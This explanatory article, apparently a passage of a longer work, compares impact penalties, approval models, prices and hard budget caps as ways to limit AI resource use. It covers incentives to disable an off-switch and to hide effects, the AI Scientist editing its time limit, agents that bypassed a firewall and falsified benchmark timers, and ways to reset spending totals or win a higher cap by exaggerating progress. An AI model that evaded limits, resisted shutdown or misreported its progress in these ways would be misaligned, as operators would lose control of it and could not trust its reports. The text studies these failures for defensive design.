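- ∅ is the action of doing nothing for one step.
- PENALTY adds up the changes over all auxiliary goals, and the vertical bars make gains and losses count equally.
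- SCALE is the total the system could score after doing nothing, which turns the penalty into a proportion.
- λ is the price.

Suppose a system needs 2 machines for its task and could take 10 spare ones. It can take them only during the current step, after which another team takes whatever is left. The system could now score 10 on each of three auxiliary goals, so SCALE is 30. Each extra machine would add 1 point to the first score, 2 to the second and nothing to the third. The task earns nothing with fewer than 2 machines and 0.95 with 2, and each further machine adds 0.005.

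| Machines taken | Task reward | PENALTY / SCALE | Net reward at λ = 0.5 | Net reward at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 6/30 = 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.948 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 30/30 = 1 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

At any λ between 0.05 and 4.75, the system takes exactly 2 machines. It would still take only 2 if the machines were idle and free, because the charge is for what it could do with them. In principle, the same formula can also charge for access, such as an administrator's password.

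But this result holds only if the offer is brief. If the machines stay available, a system that does nothing now can still take them a step later, so its auxiliary scores already include them. With a discount factor of 0.996, as in Turner and colleagues' experiments, waiting one step lowers a score by only 0.4%. PENALTY / SCALE for taking all ten then falls from 1 to about 0.003, and at λ = 0.5 the system takes them all. The formula therefore penalizes a gain in power heavily only if doing nothing would have left that power out of reach.

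Turner and colleagues found a version of this problem with an off-switch. If an auxiliary goal gives a point for every step the system stays on, the penalty for disabling the switch should be about 250 points, but the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1. To fix this, they predict what happens if the system acts once and then waits, and compare that with waiting throughout. This works for the switch because, by the end of the wait, the system that only waited is off and the one that disabled the switch is still on. It wouldn't help with machines that are still available when the waiting ends.

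In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents the method as a way to reduce an agent's impact but says it does not reliably prevent agents from seeking power.

### Choosing the baseline

Changing the baseline can completely change an agent's behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues show this with two conveyor belts, one carrying sushi towards a hungry customer and the other carrying a vase towards a drop.

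| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world at the start | The agent takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it is an irreversible change |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent earns its reward for rescuing the vase, then puts it back on the belt to break |
| The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent pays too little for delayed effects unless it also predicts them |

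The last baseline, stepwise inaction, penalizes each action once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a rescue. But if the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash. The agent would then face no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say this is hard to define in general.

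Turner and colleagues tested their method in five small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals. With stepwise inaction and the look-ahead, the agent avoided the side effect in all five. Relative reachability failed two, one because it does not penalize gains and the other because of its baseline. They expect relative reachability to pass with their design choices, so the experiment is better evidence for those choices than for using auxiliary goals instead of reachability.

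Charging for gains matters most when someone wants to switch the agent off. An agent can do more when it is on than when it is off, so a charge on losses alone does not discourage it from disabling its off switch. But a charge on gains can also hold back improvements that people want, as Krakovna and colleagues point out.

### SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, extended the method to SafeLife, a game on a large grid where cells live and die by simple rules and a small disturbance can spread. Agents earned reward for making grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Their reward did not depend on green cells, so the researchers measured side effects as the difference between the final green patterns and what those patterns would have been without the agent.

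Random goals would have been too hard to learn in a world with billions of states. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view into one number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could do this, then trained with the charge for 3.9 million more in the basic set-up. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a charge.

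| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Make grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Make grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A simpler charge on every cell that differed from its starting state reduced side effects well in the three tasks without random changes, but agents under this charge earned less. When yellow cells appeared at random, these agents usually earned nothing.

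These were good results for 2020, and surprisingly, one meaningless goal was enough. But the agents were small networks, and in the main comparison the researchers tested them on the levels they had trained on. In separate runs on the easiest task, the charged agent still caused just over half the side effects of the uncharged one. The charge also affects only what the agent eventually learns, so it doesn't prevent damaging mistakes during training.

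### Tests on language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by evaluating finished agents. It also describes guards that work from outside the model, such as POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse.

The method closest to attainable utility preservation is in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which replaces the auxiliary goals with a panel of weaker AI overseers. An action's charge is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for a cautious default. The software raises λ after each violation and lowers it after each step without one, so the average violation rate approaches a target the operator chooses.

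One test of this approach used text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the possible actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged one concern, such as honesty or harm. In one game, the violation rate was 21.5% without a charge and 12.7% with a target of 15%, at about the same game reward. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2%, but the reward fell from 54 to 39.5, not far above the 35 earned by always choosing the safest action. A similar panel also limited a coding agent instructed to insert security flaws.

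Overman and Bayati caution that their method controls an average rate and is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. It has to observe violations to adjust, and it assumes that the default action is harmless.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalised agents for doing favours that damaged the work of an absent team. The harmful share of favours set up as traps fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The overall rate of doing favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the agents asking for help succeeded less often by the same amount. Automatic reports of the errors an action had caused seemed instead to help agents keep doing favours in safer ways. These experiments penalised violations and damage, but neither penalised an agent for gaining power.

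### Auxiliary goals and second agents

Auxiliary goals capture a side effect only if it changes the system's ability to achieve them. A system that sends a patient's medical record to the wrong person may do serious harm while leaving its own abilities almost unchanged. Turner and colleagues reply that abilities tend to rise and fall together, because a broken machine or a spilled tin of paint gets in the way of many goals at once. In their grid worlds, five random goals were enough. For richer settings they suggest goals learned from related work, so a factory robot might use goals learned from handling vases and cleaning floors. This argument is convincing for broken equipment but not for the medical record, because that harm falls on the patient rather than on anything the system uses.

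The calculation can also leave out power that a second agent gains. Suppose the system launches a helper that collects the ten machines but takes orders from nobody. The system's auxiliary scores barely change, so the charge is almost zero. If the helper obeyed the system, its machines would raise those scores, and the charge would apply.

Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison covers the whole world, so it would count the helper in either case. They argue that a system committed to low impact would want its future copies to have low impact too, but admit that this is not fully reassuring. They also accept that many low-impact systems could together have a large impact.

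Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two low-impact AIs to aim a laser that can deflect an asteroid. Each AI works out one coordinate and considers only worlds in which the other is off. Each counts as low-impact because its coordinate alone would not deflect the asteroid, but with both coordinates the laser hits it. To prevent unwanted combinations, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. They call this a patch for one problem, and note that running out of objections to an idea does not prove it safe.

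### Pressure towards zero impact

The easiest way to avoid the charge is to do nothing. In SafeLife, agents became more cautious at λ = 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, which left the agent unable to pursue anything else, so finishing incurred the full charge of λ. The task reward was 1, and no agent finished when λ was above 1. A service that shuts down after each job could have the same problem unless its developers exempt the planned shutdown.

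When agents were trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for results, their success rate fell to zero in every run. *RLVP* (2026) calls this the inaction trap. The remedy was to keep rewarding results, reward compliance as well as penalise violations, and include examples of compliant behaviour in training.

Developers might instead start with a very high price and lower it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions may change nothing, and the next may take the system straight to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe price, since even news that the system had acted could influence economic policy or later AI development. They suggest hiding from observers whether the system is on, and exempting the effects people want from the charge.

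A system could also lower its measured impact by hiding what it did. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's definitions measures impact by how much evidence an ideal reasoner would need, perhaps 50 years later, to tell whether the system had ever been on. This seems to reward concealment. They answer that a system that reshaped the world would leave traces almost everywhere, so concealing a large change should be much harder than not making one.

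### Learned models of approval

Drexler suggests that charges could also be based on predictions of what people would object to. Developers could train a model on news, fiction, law, court records and films, which contain an enormous number of human reactions to what others do. Volunteers could then look for cases that the model gets wrong. Drexler thinks such a model could help developers build low-impact systems in Armstrong's sense, because it would indicate which effects people consider significant.

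An approval model could put a high charge on sending out the medical record, an action for which the other two schemes charge almost nothing. It could also distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, whereas attainable utility preservation charges for both.

| Action | Resource price | Attainable utility charge | Approval charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting an archive to save storage | Negative, since it saves storage | High if an auxiliary goal needs the archive | High if the system predicts the loss |
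| Sending a medical record to the wrong person | Almost none | Almost none | High if the system predicts the mistake |
| Taking ten idle machines instead of two | Low if idle machines are cheap | High if the offer is brief | Depends on whether people would mind |

The last column depends on the system's own predictions. Drexler writes that an approval model may miss unpredictable, unintended consequences but still judge predicted and intended ones well, which makes it a better check on perverse plans than on accidents. He thinks approval may be fairly easy to define for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks that affect human affairs broadly, partly because people disagree.

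Krakovna and colleagues are more doubtful about how well an agent can learn a general habit of avoiding side effects from human oversight, since that depends on how varied its lessons are. They expect a built-in penalty to be more robust, though they would combine the two. Since then, language models have learned from much of the material that Drexler listed, and Overman and Bayati's five overseers are close to a working approval model. They showed that the overseers' judgements can serve as charges in a game, where mistakes do little harm.

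Drexler thinks the model will predict whether people would be concerned about an action more reliably than whether they would approve of it. In his view, the system should ask a person when the model predicts concern but leaves approval uncertain.

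## Prices compared with hard budget caps

Every charge described so far lets a system use any amount of a resource if the gain is large enough. A hard cap limits use regardless of the gain. Developers can set a price and a cap that lead to the same resource use, but the two give a system different incentives to evade them and fail in different circumstances.

### Three ways to limit use

Suppose an agent uses paid tools to answer research questions. Its developers could subtract a penalty from its score for every dollar it spends, as in the earlier examples.

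Designers could instead write a cap into the objective. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as the quality of the agent's answer, from 0 to 1, if the total cost is at most B, and zero otherwise. If B is $50, an answer of quality 0.9 earns 0.9 whether the tools cost $5 or $50, and nothing if they cost $51. Once the agent has exceeded the cap, further spending doesn't lower its reward, so a bill of $5,000 is scored the same as one of $51.

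The third arrangement leaves the objective unchanged and places the limit in the agent's environment. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide to the agents that Anthropic hosts for its customers, describes such a cap. The platform adds up the cost of the tokens used in a session and pauses the session when the total reaches the cap, regardless of the agent's objective or the habits it learned in training.

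The difference between the last two matters when enforcement fails. If the platform stopped tracking spending, an agent that planned by Liu and colleagues' reward would still stop at $50, because going over would earn it no reward. An agent limited only by the platform's cap would keep spending as long as that improved its answer.

### The shadow price of a cap

Mathematicians call the search for the best result within a limit constrained optimisation. The standard method, named after Joseph-Louis Lagrange, turns the limit into a price. For the earlier exponential example with a cap of B units, the function to study (the Lagrangian) is

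L = V(1 − e^(−kr)) − λ(r − B)

where λ is the shadow price, the amount by which the score would rise if the cap were one small unit looser, per unit. Apart from the constant λB, this is the earlier net score with λ in place of the price p. When the cap binds, the system uses all B units, and the shadow price equals the marginal benefit at that point:

λ = Vk e^(−kB)

When a system has no use for more than the cap allows, λ is zero. The table gives the results for V = 100 and k = 0.5.

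| Cap | Score | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 86.5 | 6.8 |
| 6.4 units | 96.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 units | 99.3 | 0.3 |

A cap of 6.4 units therefore leads to the same use as a price of 2 points per unit. A developer who knew V and k exactly could choose either.

The shadow price can be very high when a job is worth nothing until it is finished. If a job worth 100 points takes 61 minutes and the cap is 60, the system scores zero. Raising the cap by one minute would add 100 points, but raising it by a second minute would add nothing more.

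### Equal use, different motives

A price and a cap lead to different resource use once a system becomes more efficient, because a cap gives the system no reason to use less than the limit. Suppose a new method makes each unit twice as effective, so that k rises to 1. The system with a price of 2 points per unit cuts its use from 6.4 units to 3.9, while the capped system still uses 6.4.

The two systems also differ in how much they could gain by escaping the restraint.

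| | Price of 2 | Cap of 6.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Use when V = 100 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Most it could gain by escaping | 17 points | 4 points |
| Use when V = 100 million | 34 | 6.4 |
| Most it could gain by escaping | 72 points | 4 million points |

On the everyday job, the priced system has more to gain from escaping its restraint. The price applies to every unit, including those the system would use anyway, so a lower rate or a meter that misses some of its use raises its score even if its behaviour stays the same. The capped system gains only from additional units, which are worth little by the time it reaches the cap. On the job of enormous value, the capped system has more to gain, because it loses 4% of a very large sum to the cap, while the price hardly restrains the priced system.

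The capped system would gain from a larger allowance, which it might get by changing a setting, making the meter undercount or persuading the operator. These incentives depend on how the developer writes the cap into the objective. If the objective gives a score of zero whenever spending exceeds $50, persuading the operator to allow $100 doesn't help. If the objective instead uses the operator's current limit, persuading the operator to raise that limit lets the system achieve a higher score.

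### When a price does better than a cap

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a planner should regulate an activity, such as pollution, by setting a price or by fixing the amount. Both methods give the same result if the planner knows all the costs and benefits, but the results can differ if the planner has to set the price or amount in advance and the producer later learns something the planner doesn't know.

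An operator faces a similar problem when it doesn't know how useful resources will be on an AI system's next job. Suppose the marginal task value is a − r, where r is the amount used and a is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The system learns the value of a before it starts. Each unit it uses also harms others, for example by slowing down a shared server. The ideal amount of use makes marginal task value equal to marginal harm.

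| Marginal harm | a | Ideal use | Use under the best price | Use under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 3r | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3r | 12 | 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

If marginal harm is constant at 4, a price of 4 makes the system take the harm fully into account, and nothing is lost. The best cap is 6. When a is 8, this cap is 2 units too high, so the system uses 2 units that do more harm than good. The excess of harm over benefit rises steadily from 0 to 2 over those units, so the loss is half of 2 × 2, or 2 points. When a is 12, the cap prevents the use of 2 worthwhile units, and the loss is again 2 points.

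If marginal harm is 3r, each additional unit does more harm than the last. Under the best price, 7.5, the system's use varies between 0.5 and 4.5 units even though the ideal amount barely changes, and the average loss is 4.5 points. A cap of 2.5 units is always within half a unit of the ideal and loses only 0.5 points.

Weitzman's general formula, put in these terms, is

advantage of the price = σ²(s − h) / 2s²

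where σ² is the variance of a (here 4), s is how steeply marginal task value falls with use (here 1), and h is how steeply marginal harm rises. It gives +2 in the first case and −4 in the second, matching the differences between the losses. A cap does better whenever marginal harm rises more steeply than marginal task value falls. More uncertainty increases the cost of choosing the wrong instrument but doesn't change which one is better.

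The formula also shows that a price is dangerous when s is close to zero. Extra units then stay almost equally useful, so a small mistake in the price causes a huge change in use. Weitzman concluded that planners will often prefer to set quantities, because this is better at avoiding very bad mistakes. One of his examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would bring in the cheapest aircraft, but nobody could be sure how many would come, and too few would be a disaster.

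Kaplow and Shavell (2002) credit Weitzman, William Baumol and Wallace Oates with the view, now common among economists, that either a price or a cap can be superior. Which one suits an AI system depends on how harm grows with resource use. An extra hour on a rented processor probably does about as much harm as the hour before, which favours a price. Harm may rise much faster once a system has enough processors to run copies of itself that its operator can't find, or enough access to shut other users out. A cap suits those cases better, provided the operator can count the resource.

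Weitzman found that prices do relatively better when many independent producers share the task. If a hundred services need extra processors at different times, their total use under a price stays fairly steady, and the processors go to whichever services have the most valuable work. This advantage shrinks as the services' needs become more alike, and services whose needs all rise and fall together behave like a single producer. A thousand copies of one model would behave almost that way if they all discovered the same profitable use for processors.

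Some of the price's disadvantage comes from charging the same amount for every unit. If the system were charged 3r for each further unit, it would use exactly 2 units or exactly 3, and there would be no loss. Weitzman mentions schedules like this but sets them aside, assuming they are too costly for planners to use. A developer can write a rising charge into an objective almost as easily as a flat one, but then needs to know the whole harm curve and not just its height at one point.

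Weitzman also notes that there may be no price that leads to a given quantity. With the earlier linear benefit, for example, no price makes the system stop at 10 units, but a cap of 10 does.

### How language-model agents handle budgets

Telling an agent about its budget helps, but doesn't reliably keep it within the limit. Liu and colleagues gave agents 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50, and a choice of 20 tools that cost between 5 and 50 per call. Without prices in the prompt, GPT-4.1 mini stayed within the budget on 34.5% of tasks. With prices and a running total, it did so on 67.2%. The same change raised the rate for GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, from 24.7% to 87.6%. The agents often overspent by retrying calls that had failed.

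All the methods that blocked unaffordable calls kept every task within the budget, but they differed in how many tasks the agent solved. Liu and colleagues' own method uses a second model to simulate the rest of the agent's plan before each call. It divides the price of each planned call by the chance that it will give the agent what it needs, so a call that costs 10 and works half the time counts as 20. If the projected total is too high, the software blocks the call and shows the agent the forecast. GPT-4.1 mini solved 63.8% of tasks with this method, compared with 30.9% when it only had prices in the prompt.

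The capped agent also used an average of 24.9, half of what the cap allowed. A maximiser under a cap would have kept making calls, since another call could always make the answer slightly more certain. These agents usually stop once they think they have an answer, so they can be more frugal than their incentives require.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, built a search method that behaves more like the capped maximiser. It keeps a tree of partial lines of research, and a language model rates how promising each one is. The chance of continuing a line is proportional to its rating raised to the power 1/b, where b is the fraction of the budget left. If two lines are rated 0.8 and 0.4, the higher-rated one is twice as likely to be chosen at the start. With a quarter of the budget left, the exponent is 4 and the higher-rated one is 16 times as likely to be chosen.

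On four sets of questions that require several searches, this tree search with 5 tool calls did as well as or better than a simpler method with 20, which ran complete attempts until the budget was gone and took a majority vote. With the model GPT-OSS-20B, the tree search gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the simpler method. Like the simpler method, the tree search generally continues until it reaches a limit, even after finding an answer, in case another line leads to a better one. It therefore uses fewer resources only when the operator sets a lower cap.

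### Training agents to keep to a budget

Agents can also learn to respect budgets. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in two simulated environments. In AppWorld, the agent writes code to operate apps on a user's behalf, with a budget of steps, tokens or calls to the apps. In BabyAI, it moves around a grid and handles objects, with a budget of turns. The agent saw its total budget at the start and how much was left after every turn.

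They compared ten rewards that took the budget into account and one that counted only task success. The table shows six of the ten. A success is worth 1 before any deduction. The last column gives how far each design fell below the best design at each budget, averaged across budgets, in percentage points of tasks solved within budget.

| Reward design | Success at half the budget | Success at 1.5 times the budget | Gap to the best |
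|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the attempt at the limit | 1 | Impossible | 7.6 |
| Pay nothing if over budget | 1 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Pay −1 if over budget | 1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Charge from the first unit | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Charge only for the excess | 1 | 0.75 | 14.0 |
| Charge for the excess, plus a learned price for going over | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.9 |

Liu and colleagues' reward, in the second row, did about as well as the one in the fourth row, which is close to an ordinary resource price. On this measure, it made little difference whether the objective contained a cap or a price. Charging only for use above the budget did badly, probably because the charge never exceeds 0.5. An agent that succeeds using three times its budget still earns 0.5, which is more than it would earn by failing within budget.

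Stopping attempts at the budget limit during training did worse than letting them continue past it and giving them zero reward. An agent that is always cut off never experiences the consequences of overspending, and its perfect record during training doesn't show that it would stop on its own. A reward of −1 for overspending generally produced the agents that kept to their budgets most often, but they solved fewer tasks, perhaps because they became hesitant near the limit.

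The learned price in the last row is an example of a Lagrange multiplier. Lamb and colleagues set a target that at most 5% of attempts go over budget. After each round of training, the software raises the price of going over if the rate was above 5% and lowers it if it was below. For the larger model, a round in which 45% of attempts overspend raises the price by 0.024. Each budget has its own price, so an agent can't make up for breaking tight budgets by keeping to generous ones. The price also has an upper limit, so the rate may never fall to 5%.

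The larger model trained with budgets of 10 to 29 steps, but the better designs kept their advantage at budgets from 4 to 36. They also kept it on harder AppWorld tasks and, without further training, on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. In AppWorld, agents generally used more steps and tokens when the stated budget was larger, as expected of a system with little reason to stay below its limit. Their use of app calls depended much more on task difficulty.

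Agents also shifted work to a resource that their budget didn't count. With a budget of 10 steps, the larger model made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 when it had 32 steps. The prompt had recommended this, so the model wasn't gaming the budget. But a cap on steps alone leaves the number of calls unlimited, just as a price on steps alone would.

Once a "pay nothing" agent exceeds its budget, its payment no longer depends on the size of the overrun, so a planner would have no reason to keep the overrun small. The trained agents nevertheless had comparatively small overruns, another case in which a trained habit differs from what planning by the same reward would imply. No design produced perfect compliance, and Lamb and colleagues write that a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

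### Attempts to extend a limit

A well-known case of an AI system trying to loosen its own limit is the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. It uses language models to think of research ideas, run experiments and write papers. In one run, when its experiments hit a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In another, it edited a script so that the script kept restarting itself.

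Many people took this as a sign that the system had gone rogue. *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a sceptical reply from Jimmy Koppel, who had looked into the case. The coding tool involved shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. If the program ran out of time, allowing more time is an obvious fix. The limit also appears to have been in the experiment's code, which the system was supposed to edit, not in the software that ran the system.

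The case is therefore weak evidence of a drive to acquire resources, but a clear example of a badly placed cap. As with the 61-minute job, a little more time may turn a worthless unfinished experiment into a valuable one. A system that tries whatever clears an error can get that extra time without planning to escape. Sakana AI suggests running the system in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its code can affect.

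Agents have since evaded other controls. In cases described earlier, one agent opened a connection that could bypass a firewall, and others falsified the timers on a speed benchmark. The timer cases also matter for caps, because a cap that relies on a false reading never takes effect.

An agent may be able to renew its budget without changing the cap. Docker, whose software runs agents with spending caps, explains in its documentation that the running totals are kept only in memory. Restarting the server resets them to zero, even when the agent resumes a stored conversation. An agent with permission to restart the server could therefore give itself a new budget each time.

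### Combining a price with a cap

A cap can stop work just before it becomes useful. In Avilla's demonstration, an agent had to write a report on a software market under a 10-cent cap, which was deliberately set too low. The session paused after 11 tool calls, before the agent had written anything. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent finished the report at a total cost of $1.83. The platform had kept the agent's files and conversation, so the earlier work wasn't lost, as it would have been if the cap had ended the session.

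That cap also covers only the cost of model tokens. If the agent could order goods or hire people, that spending would not count towards it. An operator needs a separate cap for each resource that matters, and influence and goodwill are no easier to cap than to price.

A price has the opposite weakness, because it permits very heavy resource use when the stakes are high. The table shows this for the earlier inverse-power benefit, V(1 − r^(−0.5)).

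| Arrangement | Use when V = 100 | Use when V = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 2 | 8.5 | 85,500 |
| Cap of 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 8.5 | 20 |

If the job is worth 100 million points, the cap gives up about 22 million of them. But that value may be too high, for example because of a misplaced decimal point in the objective or because the system overestimates how much its work matters. With a price, the system would then use more resources than the job justifies, whereas a cap limits use to 20 units however wrong the value is.

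Weitzman (2018) notes in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that a well-chosen combination of a price and a cap can't do worse on average than either alone, since each is a special case of the combination. He traces the point to 1976 work by Marc Roberts and Michael Spence. In the earlier example with marginal harm of 3r, a price of 6 and a cap of 3 together produce the ideal amount for both values of a. When a is 8, the price stops the system at 2 units. When a is 12, the price alone would let it use 6, but the cap stops it at 3. With more than two possible values of a, some loss would usually remain.

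On everyday jobs, combining a price with a cap also removes the system's reason to tamper with the cap or ask for more. Under a price of 2, the system in the exponential example stops at 6.4 units, so it gains nothing if the cap rises from 10 to 20, and the cap's shadow price is zero. The price should therefore normally stop the system well below the cap. If the system does reach the cap, the operator knows that something unusual has happened, such as a very valuable job, a faulty meter or an error in the objective.

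When a job is extremely valuable, the cap binds again and the system again has a motive to exceed it. In the inverse-power example with V at 100 million, one more unit above the cap of 20 would be worth more than 500,000 points, which no reasonable price would offset. The cap then has to hold even if the system would gain by breaking it.

Anthropic offers developers both an advisory token budget and a hard cap. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer can tell the model Claude how many tokens it has for a whole task. Claude sees a countdown as it works, so it can set priorities and finish with a summary instead of stopping in the middle of an action. It may exceed the budget when interrupting an action would do more harm than completing it. A separate setting cuts off each response at a fixed number of tokens, but a task with many requests can still use far more in total.

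The advisory budget isn't a price, since the documentation doesn't describe a penalty for each token Claude uses. Like a price, though, it makes the model likely to stop before it reaches the enforced limit, and it depends on the model's training to work, which the enforced limit does not.

A hard cap works only if the system cannot change the cap, reset the usage count or restart the software that keeps the count. The system also shouldn't decide whether to raise the cap. Avilla describes how the platform can notify a supervising program when a session reaches its cap, and the program can then raise the cap or leave the session paused. If that program relies on the system's account of its progress, the system can get a higher cap by exaggerating how close it is to finishing.

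The cap should also rely on a different measurement from the price. If they share a token count, a fault in it disables both. An operator could base the charge on tokens and the cap on the cloud provider's bill. A system that hid tokens from the count would then still hit the cap.
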